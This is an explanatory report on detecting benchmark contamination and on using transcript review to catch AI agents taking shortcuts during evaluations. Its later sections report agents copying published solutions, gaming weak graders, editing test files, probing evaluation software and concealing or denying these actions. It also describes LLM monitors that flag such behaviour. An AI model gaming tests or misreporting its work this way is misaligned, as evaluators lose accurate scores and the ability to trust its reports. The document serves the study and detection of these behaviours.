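Training contamination can raise a model's score in both supervised and unsupervised runs, so rerunning the same questions can't reveal it. Some detection methods search the training data or the model's behaviour for traces of the questions, which would be evidence of exposure. Others compare scores on old and new questions to check for inflation, meaning points the model would not have earned on questions it had never seen.

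Exposure to a benchmark's questions during training may not raise a model's score. A developer can also inflate a score without training on the questions, for example by releasing whichever version of the model did best on the benchmark.

| Method | Access needed | Common cause of a false alarm | Common cause of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for overlapping text | Training data | The question quotes a widely copied source | The training data held a paraphrase or translation |
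| Comparing question orders | Probabilities for text the tester supplies | Related questions sit next to each other | The model saw the questions once, or in another order |
| Completion from memory | Ordinary answers | The text is easy to guess | The model remembers the answer but not the wording |
| Probability of the text | Probabilities for text the tester supplies | The text is commonplace | Later training hid the traces |
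| Old questions against new ones | Scores for several models on both sets | The new questions are unusually hard for this model | The comparison models also saw the old questions |

### Searching the training data

The most direct method is to search the training data for the questions. A program cuts each question into short runs of words and looks for the same runs in the data. Few developers publish their training data, so usually only the developer can run the search. Many do so before training, to remove benchmark questions, but outsiders have to trust the result. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) point out in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* that this filtering can fail because of bugs or because the developer checked for only some benchmarks.

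A match can occur even if the question was not in the model's training data. The reading test SQuAD takes its passages from Wikipedia, so training on Wikipedia exposes a model to the passages but not necessarily to the questions about them. Matching can also miss a question that was paraphrased in the training data, because the paraphrase may share no long run of words with the original.

An outsider without the training data can only approximate a search of it. Reddy M (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, applied a word-overlap method to 513 questions from MMLU, a test of academic subjects, and flagged 13.8% of them. The figure for philosophy was 66.7%, but the sample covered 57 subjects, so this may be only 6 questions out of 9. The study audited six models using public interfaces and open benchmarks, without their training data, so its overlap figures can't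 show that any of the models trained on the flagged questions.

### The published order of the questions

Benchmarks usually circulate as files with the questions in a fixed order. A model that has read the same file several times may learn which question follows which, and Oren and colleagues built a statistical test on this. The tester joins the questions into one long text in the published order and obtains its log-probability, a measure of how likely the model finds it. The tester then shuffles the questions and repeats the measurement. If the model has never seen the file, the published order should be no more probable than any other. With $m$ shuffles, of which $b$ are more probable than the published order,

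$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

If 2 of 99 shuffles are more probable than the published order, $p$ is 0.03.

With $m$ shuffles, the p-value can't fall below $1/(m+1)$, so strong evidence requires many shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore prefer a version that splits the file into groups of neighbouring questions. For each group, the tester subtracts the average log-probability of the shuffled versions from the log-probability of the published version, then tests whether the average difference across groups is above zero.

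To find out how sensitive the test is, the researchers trained a small model (1.4 billion parameters) on Wikipedia text mixed with ten sets of benchmark questions. The test missed all three sets that appeared once and detected all seven that appeared at least ten times. In a second experiment, the test began to detect sets reliably at around four copies.

Oren and colleagues tested four public models on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of exposure. The lowest $p$ was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on the science test ARC-Easy. This is borderline after allowing for about 30 tests. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) used the same method to test 7-billion-parameter models on multilingual benchmarks and reports contamination in every model except one version of Gemma.

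The order of the files may explain some of that disagreement. XQuAD, one of the flagged benchmarks, has several questions about each passage. Its published order can keep related questions together, so even a model that has never seen the file may assign that order a higher probability than a shuffled one. Oren and colleagues had this problem with MMLU, and excluded 14 of its 57 files because the test flagged them for models that could not have seen them, such as GPT-2, which predates MMLU.

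The test also needs probabilities for text that the tester supplies, and many providers of closed models don't return these. It works only if the model saw the questions nearly word for word and in their original order, so it would detect nothing if a developer shuffled them before training.

### Completing and recognising the text

A tester can look for earlier exposure in a closed model with a completion test, giving the model the start of a question and checking whether it continues word for word. Another version hides one of the answer options and asks the model to fill it in. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites a result in which GPT-4 filled in hidden MMLU answers in 57% of cases, well above chance.

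A correct completion doesn't prove exposure. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models can complete text word for word without having explicitly trained on it. Guessing is also easier when less of the text remains, and *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) examines this source of error. A failed completion is also weak evidence that the model hasn't seen the question, because it may remember that the answer is C without remembering the wording.

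If probabilities are available, the tester can measure recognition without asking for a recitation. The simplest statistic is the average log-probability of a text's $T$ tokens:

$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

A model usually assigns higher probability to text it was trained on. A refinement called Min-K% averages the probabilities of only the least probable tokens, for example the lowest 20%, because unseen text tends to contain a few words that the model rates as unlikely. Privacy researchers developed many of these methods under the name membership inference.

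It is hard to decide how high a value must be to suggest earlier exposure. A plain sentence is more probable than an unusual one even if the model has seen neither, so the tester needs similar text for comparison that the model certainly hasn't seen. Studies of these methods have sometimes chosen that text badly. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) notes that in WikiMIA, a common set for testing the detectors, the seen and unseen texts may come from different periods, so a detector could do well just by telling older text from newer. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) matches seen and unseen texts on quality, period and vocabulary to avoid this problem, and includes an unmatched version to measure how much the mismatch matters.

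Recent studies report low accuracy for these methods. According to *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025), the methods that need less computation often do no better than random guessing. A stronger method, which compares the suspect model with specially trained reference models, clearly beat chance but needs too much computation for routine use. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested detection methods on 25 open models with up to 27 billion parameters. The methods solved 201 of 335 detection challenges (60%), and the study concludes that they are too unreliable for certifying that a benchmark is clean.

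Detection works less well on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. A developer can train such a model on worked solutions to the test questions, while an outside tester has only the questions and final answers. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tested existing detectors on deliberately contaminated models. Reinforcement learning after the exposure hid the evidence. Training already advanced reasoning models on the questions and worked solutions left hardly any evidence. Most leading models now reason in this way, so a negative result from these detectors is only weak evidence that such a model has not seen the questions.

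### What models recited from SWE-bench Verified

Completion tests can still produce striking positive results. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI reports that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or specific details of the task description, for at least some of the benchmark's programming tasks. OpenAI concluded that all the models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

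GPT-5 did the probing. For each task, it received the description, the accepted fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to draw details out of another model (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash Preview). A judge model rated how much task-specific information each response contained, and a second judge checked the strongest cases to confirm that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. People then reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

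In one example, Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identifier and produced the corrected pattern for validating usernames, including the final two characters that the fix had changed. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5.2 produced the two new lines correctly but put them before a step that looks up the username, whereas the real fix puts them after it. The model also labelled its answer as approximate. OpenAI therefore overstates the match when it writes that the model output the "exact gold patch", meaning the accepted fix. The output is still good evidence of exposure, since GPT-5.2 had only a short hint.

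These recitations don't show where the models encountered the text. The tasks come from the public histories of popular software projects, so a model could have learned a fix from the project without reading the benchmark. The source makes little difference to the score, because both contain the answer.

OpenAI found a different sign of earlier exposure in the tasks GPT-5.2 solved. It had audited 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% had serious flaws, such as tests that required a function name missing from the description. GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called edit_only, and the model's reasoning showed that it knew this parameter from around version 4.1 of the Django web framework. An experienced Django programmer might also know the parameter,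 but someone relying on the description alone would have no reason to add it.

OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks each model could recite, or how many points the exposure added. It says that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, because they had extra information for passing the underspecified tests. The probing was persistent and tailored to each task, so it is good at detecting that some exposure occurred, but its results can't be treated as a measured rate of exposure.

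### Old questions against fresh ones

To measure how much earlier exposure inflates a score, a tester needs questions that the model hasn't seen. In an early and much-cited comparison, GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming contest site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues treat this as a sign of memorisation. Chance can't plausibly explain such a large gap, but the recent problems may have been harder, which could explain part of it.

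Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) took much more care over difficulty in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems imitating GSM8K, a popular 2021 test of school arithmetic. They matched the two sets on the estimated number of steps in each solution and the size of the answers. People wrote all the new problems without help from language models.

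Three checks compared the new problems with the old ones from GSM8K. Annotators who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time over 1,205 attempts, which is not significantly better than the 20% expected from guessing. Fourteen other annotators solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes, so the new set may be slightly easier, although a test with so few people could miss a modest difference. Two older models, trained only on text from before GSM8K appeared, did about equally well on both sets.

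Scores fell by up to about 8 points on the new problems, and almost every version of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on them. With more than 1,200 problems in each set, the standard error of such a drop is about 2 points for a model that gets 60% right, so chance is very unlikely to explain a drop of 8 points. The leading models of the time, including the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no drop.

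The lack of a drop in some models' scores could mean that their developers had kept the old problems out of training, or that the models were good enough at arithmetic for exposure not to matter. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it seems unlikely that the company protected only its largest model from exposure.

### Comparing the differences

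When the old and new questions aren't equally hard, other models can show how much of a drop to expect. In this invented example, the reference models are ones that the tester believes never saw the old questions:

| | Old questions | New questions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect model | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| Reference models, average | 84 | 79 | 5 |

The reference models lost 5 points, presumably because the new questions are harder. The estimated inflation is what remains of the suspect model's drop:

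$$(90 - 80) - (84 - 79) = 5$$

So difficulty explains half of the 10 lost points. The other 5 could come from exposure or chance. With 1,000 questions in each set, the suspect model's drop alone has a standard error of 1.6 points, which puts the inflation between about 2 and 8 points. With 200, the standard error is 3.5 points and the result isn't significant.

The calculation assumes that the reference models had no exposure to the old questions. If exposure had raised their old scores by 2 points, their true drop would be 3 points and the suspect model's inflation would be 7. Exposure among the reference models therefore makes the method underestimate inflation. This is a serious limitation when a benchmark is so widely used that every available model has probably been exposed to it.

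The other assumption is that, without exposure, every model would lose the same number of points when moving from the old questions to the new ones. If this is wrong, the method can overstate or understate inflation. For example, if the new questions involve longer calculations and the suspect model is unusually bad at those, the method will show inflation where there is none. A model near 100% on both sets also has less room for its two scores to differ than one in the middle of the scale.

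In *ConStat*, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) relax the assumption of a constant drop. They test about 20 reference models on both sets of questions and fit a smooth curve that gives the expected old score for each new score. In their illustration, a suspect model scores 60% on the new set and 72% on the old one. The curve predicts an old score of 37%, so the estimated inflation is 35 points. They estimate the uncertainty by repeating the calculation many times on random resamples of the questions and reference models. The method still assumes that the suspect model would follow the same curve as the reference models if it had not been exposed to the old questions.

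Dekoninck and colleagues define contamination as the score inflation itself, whatever its cause, so a model can count as contaminated without having seen the questions. They tested their method on 61 models that they deliberately trained on benchmark questions or paraphrases of them. Using new questions of the same type, it detected 60 of the 61, missing one with a true inflation of about 5 points. Using rephrased versions of the original questions, it detected 41 of the 46 models trained on the exact wording. Its estimates of inflation also followed the true inflation closely. The best older detector, based on text probabilities, found 43 of the 61 models, even with thresholds tuned on questions known to be unseen, which a real auditor wouldn't have.

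These detection rates come from small models with heavy, deliberate exposure, and the choice of new questions can change the answer completely. The small model Phi-2 shows this well:

- On Zhang and colleagues' human-written problems, it scored 6 points lower than on GSM8K.
- On new problems that GPT-4 Turbo wrote in the style of GSM8K, ConStat found no significant inflation.
- With MathQA, a different mathematics test, as the new set, ConStat estimated an inflation of 36 points.

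The researchers treat the last figure with caution because MathQA required an immediate multiple-choice answer, while GSM8K let the model reason first, which suited Phi-2.

The methods can also give conflicting results on whether a score is inflated at all. ConStat estimated that Mistral-7B's score on GSM8K was about 8 points too high, and Zhang and colleagues found a drop across the Mistral family. Yet Oren and colleagues' order test gave $p = 0.51$ for the same model and benchmark. The questions may have appeared in Mistral-7B's training data too few times, or in a different order, for the order test to detect them, or the data may have included similar questions rather than the test questions themselves.

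The GSM1k and ConStat results about particular models are now mainly of historical interest. Top models had already passed 95% on GSM8K by mid-2024, so there is little inflation left to find. Repeating the exercise on harder tests is expensive. Zhang and colleagues collected 2,108 problems and kept 1,205, and scientists would have to write new questions for a benchmark such as GPQA Diamond. New questions also have to stay secret to remain fresh, and the researchers had promised to publish theirs by June 2025.

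### Matched tasks for an agent benchmark

Writing new tasks for agents is even harder, so *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) used existing ones. Liang and colleagues had earlier reported that models given only a task's description, without the code, were much better at naming the files that needed changing in SWE-bench Verified tasks than in tasks from other projects. The models might have memorised the fixes, but the other projects might also have been less familiar to them or had vaguer descriptions.

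Yang and colleagues paired each benchmark task with a bug fix from the same project that was not part of SWE-bench. The two fixes had to be less than about a year apart and similar in size, with descriptions of similar length. This gave 199 pairs. The researchers removed 98 pairs because at least one description named a file that the fix had changed, and one more because both of its tasks concerned the same bug.

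The models had three guesses for each of the remaining tasks. The main measure, Top-3 accuracy, counts a task as a success if any of the guesses is a correct file.

| Model | Benchmark tasks | Matched tasks | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.640 | 0.570 | +0.070 | −0.070 to +0.210 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.710 | 0.610 | +0.100 | −0.030 to +0.230 |

Both gaps are in the direction that memory would produce, but both intervals include zero. So did the intervals from two further analyses that allowed for the pairs coming from only ten projects. For some of GPT-4.1's secondary measures, the interval excluded zero in the simplest analysis, but not when every project counted equally. The study was too small to settle the matter. Judging by the width of the intervals, a study with 100 pairs would reliably detect only gaps of about 19 points or more, and detecting a 10-point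 gap would take roughly 350 pairs.

Yang and colleagues would not attribute the gaps to contamination even if they were significant. OpenAI's reviewers had chosen the tasks in SWE-bench Verified partly because their descriptions were clear, so the files may simply be easier to identify. The matched tasks are also public and older than GPT-4.1's training cutoff, so the model may have trained on them too, which would make the gaps smaller than the true effect of exposure. Removing the descriptions that named files left unusually short ones, so the result may not apply to the benchmark as a whole.

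In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues asked the models to reproduce lines from the accepted fix, but the program that marked the answers was unreliable. Two researchers reviewed a sample of answers and agreed that five contained recognisable parts of the fix; the program had found only one of the five. Its near-zero count was therefore not good evidence that the models had memorised nothing, and Yang and colleagues drew no conclusion about how often models reproduce fixes.

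The same paper examines nine benchmark setups for three ways answers could reach a model: training, retrieval during the run, and leaks in the test software. The researchers could not rule out any of the three for any setup. In every case, they could not rule out training because they could not establish whether the tasks had been public before the model's training ended.

### How many points an exposure is worth

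Suppose a share $e$ of the questions was in the training data. Let $q_0$ be the model's success rate on those questions if it had never seen them, and $q_1$ its actual success rate. Then

$$\text{inflation} = e\,(q_1 - q_0)$$

An overlap search estimates only $e$, the share of questions that leaked. If a tenth of the questions leaked and the model would have solved 70% of those anyway, the inflation is at most 3 points, even with perfect recall. If it would have solved only 20% of those, the inflation could reach 8 points. In either case the inflation could be zero, because the model may have gained nothing from the exposure.

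Across the models Zhang and colleagues tested, the probability a model assigned to the old GSM8K problems correlated only weakly with its drop in score on fresh problems (rank correlation 0.36). The developers of the Llemma mathematics models published their training data and found a few GSM8K problems in it, but Zhang and colleagues saw hardly any drop for these models. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest drops, although it did not assign an especially high probability to the GSM8K text. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training passed on information about the correct reasoning without including the problems themselves.

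The 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved make up 6.2% of SWE-bench Verified. If it solved all of them only because of exposure during training, that exposure added 6.2 points to its score, about as much as the best published score had risen in the preceding six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%). This rough estimate would be lower if some of the solutions came from lucky guesses or general knowledge of the software, and higher if exposure also helped with ordinary tasks.

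A tester could leave out the questions that show signs of exposure and report the score on the rest. This helps only if the detector identifies exposed questions reliably. The excluded and remaining questions may also differ in difficulty. Famous problems, for example, are more likely to appear in training data and may also be easier. Comparing the suspect model with reference models on both groups of questions would correct for some of this difference, under the same assumptions as before.

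Any finding can also go out of date. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a clean benchmark may later enter training data. OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro after its probing found fewer and milder cases of exposure in Pro. But SWE-bench Pro also draws on the histories of software projects, some of them public. OpenAI later reported that the success rate of frontier models on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Those two overall rates can't show how much of the rise came from better programming.

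## Detecting outside help and shortcuts from records of runs

A transcript, the log of a run, often shows how a model reached its answers, which a success rate doesn't. It contains the task's instructions, what the model wrote, the tools it used and what they returned. Suppose two models each score a point for fixing the same software fault. One transcript shows a model testing ideas over forty steps until it finds the cause, and the other shows a model downloading the finished fix.

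*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether more work on the agent would let it solve more tasks. Records of failed runs can show this. In the logs that Mavrin studied, the model's repeated calls to a missing tool did so.

Transcripts can also reveal undocumented test conditions. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, from the US centre CAISI, reports that CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. Because the benchmark's documentation did not clearly specify whether to allow access, CAISI learned of the difference only from transcripts the other evaluators had posted.

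### Four sources of unearned points

A model can gain points that don't reflect its ability in four main ways, and each leaves a different trace.

| Source | Example | Trace in a complete transcript |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Someone gives a hint or repairs the model's work | An extra message, or a file that changes without any action by the model |
| The harness | The software hands over the answer along with the task | The answer is in the model's input before it starts work |
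| Material found online | The model finds a published solution | A search or download, then a copied answer |
| A weak grader | The model's code passes the tests but leaves the fault in place | Steps that satisfy the grader without doing the task |

Help from a person or the harness is assistance, and finding the answers online is run-time contamination. Exploiting the grader is neither, and its effect is best classed as an effect of test conditions, which include the grader. If an unsupervised run and a controlled run use the same weak grader, the extra points may cancel out when the two scores are compared, as with training contamination. Transcripts or a better grader could still reveal them.

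People use "cheating" for different parts of this list. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a CAISI post from late 2025, Hamin and Edelman apply it to a model that exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the test works, whether or not the model breaks a stated rule. They distinguish solution contamination, in which the model reaches information that gives away the answer, from grader gaming. The makers of Terminal-Bench, the set of command-line tasks, call both of these "reward hacking" and use "cheating" only for what a submitter does, such as altering the benchmark or giving an agent information about particular tasks.

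### Answers supplied by the harness

Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* describes several such cases on its public leaderboard, where companies submit results from their own harnesses. OpenBlock's agent OB-1 carried encrypted solutions inside its program. Terminal-Bench removed it, and OpenBlock apologised publicly. QuantFlow's agent Pilot uploaded each task's test files as part of its setup. QuantFlow said this was an accident, and Terminal-Bench removed the entry but invited the company to resubmit.

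ForgeCode's agent starts by writing a file of instructions for itself, and in several runs it downloaded the solution and put it in that file. This case is harder to classify because the answer came from the web but reached the model as part of its instructions. Terminal-Bench changed the scores of those trials to zero, the penalty for a model's shortcut, instead of removing the entry.

Terminal-Bench now requires a transcript for every successful trial. A judge model reads every transcript, and submitters can dispute its findings. The maintainers also plan to publish the judge so that submitters can check their results before uploading them. This is fair to honest submitters, though a dishonest one could use the judge to find out which tricks it misses.

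### How a transcript review works

People can't read every transcript when a test has thousands of runs, and spot checks will usually miss something that happens in one run in three hundred. Reviewers therefore have a language model read the transcripts first.

The reviewers write a rubric that lists what counts as a shortcut on that benchmark, with examples of what does and doesn't qualify. Each benchmark needs its own rubric, because an action that is normal on one test can invalidate the score on another. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* that an agent repairing software is supposed to read the project's files, but not a copy of the accepted fix stored beside them. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) adds that the log must include the full instructions, since a reader who hasn't seen the rules can't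 judge whether an unexpected approach broke them.

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a system that uses three models to review transcripts. Each model receives the rubric, the transcript, the original score and the intended solution, and reports any shortcuts it finds. For each shortcut, it gives a confidence from 1 to 10, lists the numbers of the relevant messages and marks whether the shortcut led directly to the successful answer. CAISI reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5.

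Giving CAISI's readers the intended solution made them much more reliable. On hacking challenges, where the secret string can be hidden in many ways, they had been mistaking legitimate solutions for cheating. Clearer rules in the task instructions also reduced false alarms.

**Human review.** CAISI began with deliberately suspicious readers that might, for example, flag every internet search. It is easier to discard false alarms than to find cases that no reader flagged. Staff then reviewed the flagged runs and tightened the rubric. Disagreement among the three readers often indicated an unclear rule. People confirmed every successful shortcut that CAISI published.

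**Calibrating on known cases.** The reviewers run the finished system on transcripts that people have already labelled and that were not used to write the rubric. This measures the system's sensitivity, which is the share of real shortcuts it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of honest runs it does not flag.

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built programming tasks in which taking a shortcut was easy. A language model used as a reader was highly effective at detecting unambiguous shortcuts, and extra hidden tests of the code improved detection only slightly. But a reader's accuracy on one benchmark may not carry over to another. Shao and colleagues' reader agreed with people on all 21 labelled runs from one benchmark, including some in which an agent opened a forbidden file but didn't use it. On another benchmark, it detected only 29 of 38 shortcuts and wrongly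 flagged 2 of 12 runs without shortcuts.

A reader's sensitivity measured on the labelled cases will also tend to be too high, because these are shortcuts that people noticed, so they are probably more obvious than average.

Other evaluators no longer have to build similar systems from scratch. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) works through an example, and CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that AISI built with Meridian Labs for this purpose.

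### Correcting a flagged rate

The share of runs that a reader flags isn't the share in which the model took a shortcut. If $t$ is the true rate, the flagged runs are the shortcuts that the reader caught plus the honest runs that it flagged by mistake:

$$\text{flagged} = t \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - t)(1 - \text{specificity})$$

Solving for $t$ gives

$$t = \frac{\text{flagged} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

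If a reader with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98% flags 10% of runs, the true rate of shortcuts is $0.08/0.78$, or about 10.3%. This is close to the flagged rate because the missed shortcuts and the false alarms nearly balance. If the same reader flags only 3% of runs, the true rate is $0.01/0.78$, or about 1.3%. Out of 1,000 runs, about 13 would contain a shortcut, and the reader would catch 10 of them. It would also flag about 20 of the 987 runs without one, so two thirds of its flags would be wrong.

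The correction depends heavily on specificity when shortcuts are rare. With a specificity of 97% instead of 98%, a flagged rate of 3% would correspond to a true rate of zero. Reviewers who expect few shortcuts therefore need either many labelled honest runs to estimate specificity precisely or people to check every flag. If people remove all the false alarms, the formula reduces to the confirmed rate divided by the sensitivity.

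### How often models take shortcuts

Hamin and Edelman report how many of CAISI's stored runs succeeded because of a shortcut. The figures are lower bounds, since the reviewers may have missed some cases.

| Benchmark | Shortcut | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Finding answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looking up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passing the tests without a real fix | 0.2% |
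| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Disabling the target without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

These averages can hide differences between models. The 0.2% on SWE-bench Verified represents five runs, all of which CAISI attributes to OpenAI's o4-mini. They amount to 1% of that model's 498 tasks, so they raised its score by up to one point and did not affect the other models' scores. On CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known software flaws, several models found the same loopholes in the same few tasks, which suggests that the main problem there was the design of those tasks.

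Failed attempts at shortcuts were much more common than successful ones. In CAISI's review of guessing on Cybench, all 14 models tried to guess the secret string at least once, and some did so in most of their attempts, but none succeeded. Several models edited the test files on SWE-bench Verified, but this had no effect because the grader restores the original files before grading.

AISI measured attempts, whether or not they worked. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on 21 July 2026, covers five models on cybersecurity tasks with defined limits. A language model read the transcripts and looked for actions that were out of scope or against the rules. Common ones were searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target and probing the evaluation software for the answer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety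 institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

| Model | Runs with an attempt |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The figure for GPT-5.4 comes from 67 of 475 runs, and the other percentages are consistent with 475 runs per model. If the runs were independent, each rate would have a standard error of about 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points. The three OpenAI models would then be too close to distinguish, while the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview would be about three standard errors. But repeated runs of the same task are probably not independent, so even that gap is less certain than this calculation suggests.

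AISI describes its rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed attempts, but this is right only if false alarms are rare. If the monitor had the 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity from the earlier example, the corrected rate for GPT-5.4 would rise to 15.5%, but the rate for Mythos Preview would fall slightly, to 7.4%. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and estimated the share of missed cases from examples that people had found.

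These attempts did not necessarily inflate any score. AISI says its staff review transcripts by hand for all its published capability results and that, as far as they know, no model has cheated in those results without being caught. A high rate of attempts is therefore a reason to read a model's transcripts closely, but it can't be used to estimate how many points to subtract from the model's score.

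It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. AISI saw no such trend across its five models and thinks that training methods matter more than ability. But CAISI's *Background* cites researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic who gave models impossible versions of common tasks and found that more capable models generally cheated more. The results may be compatible, because a model can only score on a task with no honest solution by finding a loophole, and more capable models are probably better at that.

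Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests AI systems for safety and security, publishes similar rates in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. Its press release of 1 December says that five OpenAI and Anthropic models had the lowest rates of reward hacking, between 0.7% and 9.5%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which relays a TechCrunch report, gives rates across all models from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, based on 25 scenarios. The two sets of figures may come from different versions of the tracker, since the press release has a lower minimum and doesn't list GPT-6.2 Astra among the five.

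Gray Swan funds its own public tests and says it keeps full editorial control, though it also does private evaluations for AI developers. Its scenarios test whether a model will exploit weaknesses in its objectives or scoring, so the rates depend on which weaknesses the scenarios contain. Gemini's 62.8% rate doesn't show what share of its successes on other benchmarks are false, and it can't be compared directly with AISI's figures.

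### Asking the model and reading its reasoning

Asking the model whether it took shortcuts would be quicker, but AISI found this unreliable. Models didn't consistently admit to attempts the monitor had identified, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Some said the action was allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules.

A model's written reasoning is also incomplete evidence. In AISI's runs, models often took a prohibited action without discussing it. Opus 4.7, which decides how much reasoning to write at each step, rarely wrote any for the prohibited action. In other cases, a model wrote about whether an action would be cheating and then took it. A reviewer therefore has to look mainly at what the model did.

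### Answers found during the run

Run-time contamination is easiest to study when the questions come from published work. Frontier Science, an OpenAI benchmark, includes research problems whose solutions appear in scientific papers. Shao and colleagues, most of them at Tencent and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, examined it as part of an audit of 2,385 transcripts from 15 benchmarks. They called a score misleading only if they found evidence that the test made a shortcut available, the model used it, and the grader gave credit for the result. For failures in the grader itself, such as when an empty submission received full marks on another benchmark, WildClawBench, they did not require the model to have done anything.

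GPT-5.5 and Kimi-k2.6 made 960 attempts at the Frontier Science problems and passed 494 times. The reader flagged 331 of those passes (67.0%), mostly because the model had found the source paper and copied its solution. The flagged passes make up 34% of all attempts, but the audit covered only successful ones.

On this benchmark, the reader caught 29 of 38 shortcuts and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 honest runs, giving a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 83%. With these figures, the correction formula raises the flagged rate from 67% to 84%. But twelve honest runs are far too few to estimate specificity reliably. Its 95% interval is about 55% to 95%, and that uncertainty alone would put the corrected rate anywhere between 70% and 87%. In the 53 runs that people labelled by hand, 72% of the solutions were copied. All these figures suggest that copying accounts for most of the passes.

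Shao and colleagues also estimate how much the papers raised the scores. They call the difference between a score obtained with a shortcut and one obtained without it the mislead gap:

$$G = S_{\text{exploit}} - S_{\text{intended}}$$

For a subset of Frontier Science runs, the study reports a gap of 0.447 on a scale from 0 to 1. It describes this gap as the effect of removing access to the answers, based on runs of the same tasks without the source. However, it also reports that runs closely matching a source paper averaged 0.850 and the remaining runs averaged 0.403, a difference of exactly 0.447. The gap therefore seems to compare runs that used the source paper with runs that didn't. This is weaker evidence than rerunning the same tasks with the source papers blocked, because papers that are easy to find may, for example, belong to easier problems.

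The other four cases with a comparison score have gaps between 0.621 and 1.00. All of these figures come from cases in which a shortcut was already known and a comparison was possible, and none is a benchmark average. They show how misleading a score can be, but they can't be used to estimate the typical gap.

Rerunning a test with access to outside sites blocked gives more direct evidence. Scale AI, a company that also evaluates models, found models looking up benchmark answers on Hugging Face, a site that hosts many datasets. When it blocked the site, performance fell by about 15%, according to CAISI. Some of that drop could come from losing access to legitimate material on the site.

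Whether to block the internet depends on the task. CAISI found that models mostly used it to install software packages, and on hacking challenges they also consulted ordinary documentation. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline. In its cybersecurity tests, models can install packages and visit approved sites, which removes the easiest lookups without forbidding what a human expert would do.

### What to do with flagged runs

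After the review, the tester has to decide how to score the runs in which a model took a shortcut. Suppose 80 of a model's 100 runs succeed, but reviewers flag 10 of the successes. The tester could calculate the score in three obvious ways.

| Treatment of the 10 flagged runs | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 70/100 | 70% |
| Leave them out | 70/90 | 77.8% |
| Count them as successes | 80/100 | 80% |

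Counting the ten tasks as failures assumes the model could not have solved them honestly. Leaving them out assumes it would have solved them as often as the rest, which is probably too generous, because a model has more reason to look for a shortcut when a task is hard. Counting them as successes gives the model credit it didn't earn. The best solution is to close the loophole and run the ten tasks again. Until someone does, the range from 70% to 80% is more informative than any of the three scores.

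Evaluators handle flagged trials differently. Terminal-Bench gives them zero. CAISI suggests discarding them when violations are rare and automatically marking them as failures when violations are common. It now warns models in the CVE-Bench instructions that an attempt will fail if it doesn't use the specified flaw. A zero for a violation partly measures whether the model follows instructions, which is reasonable if the tester has stated the rule.

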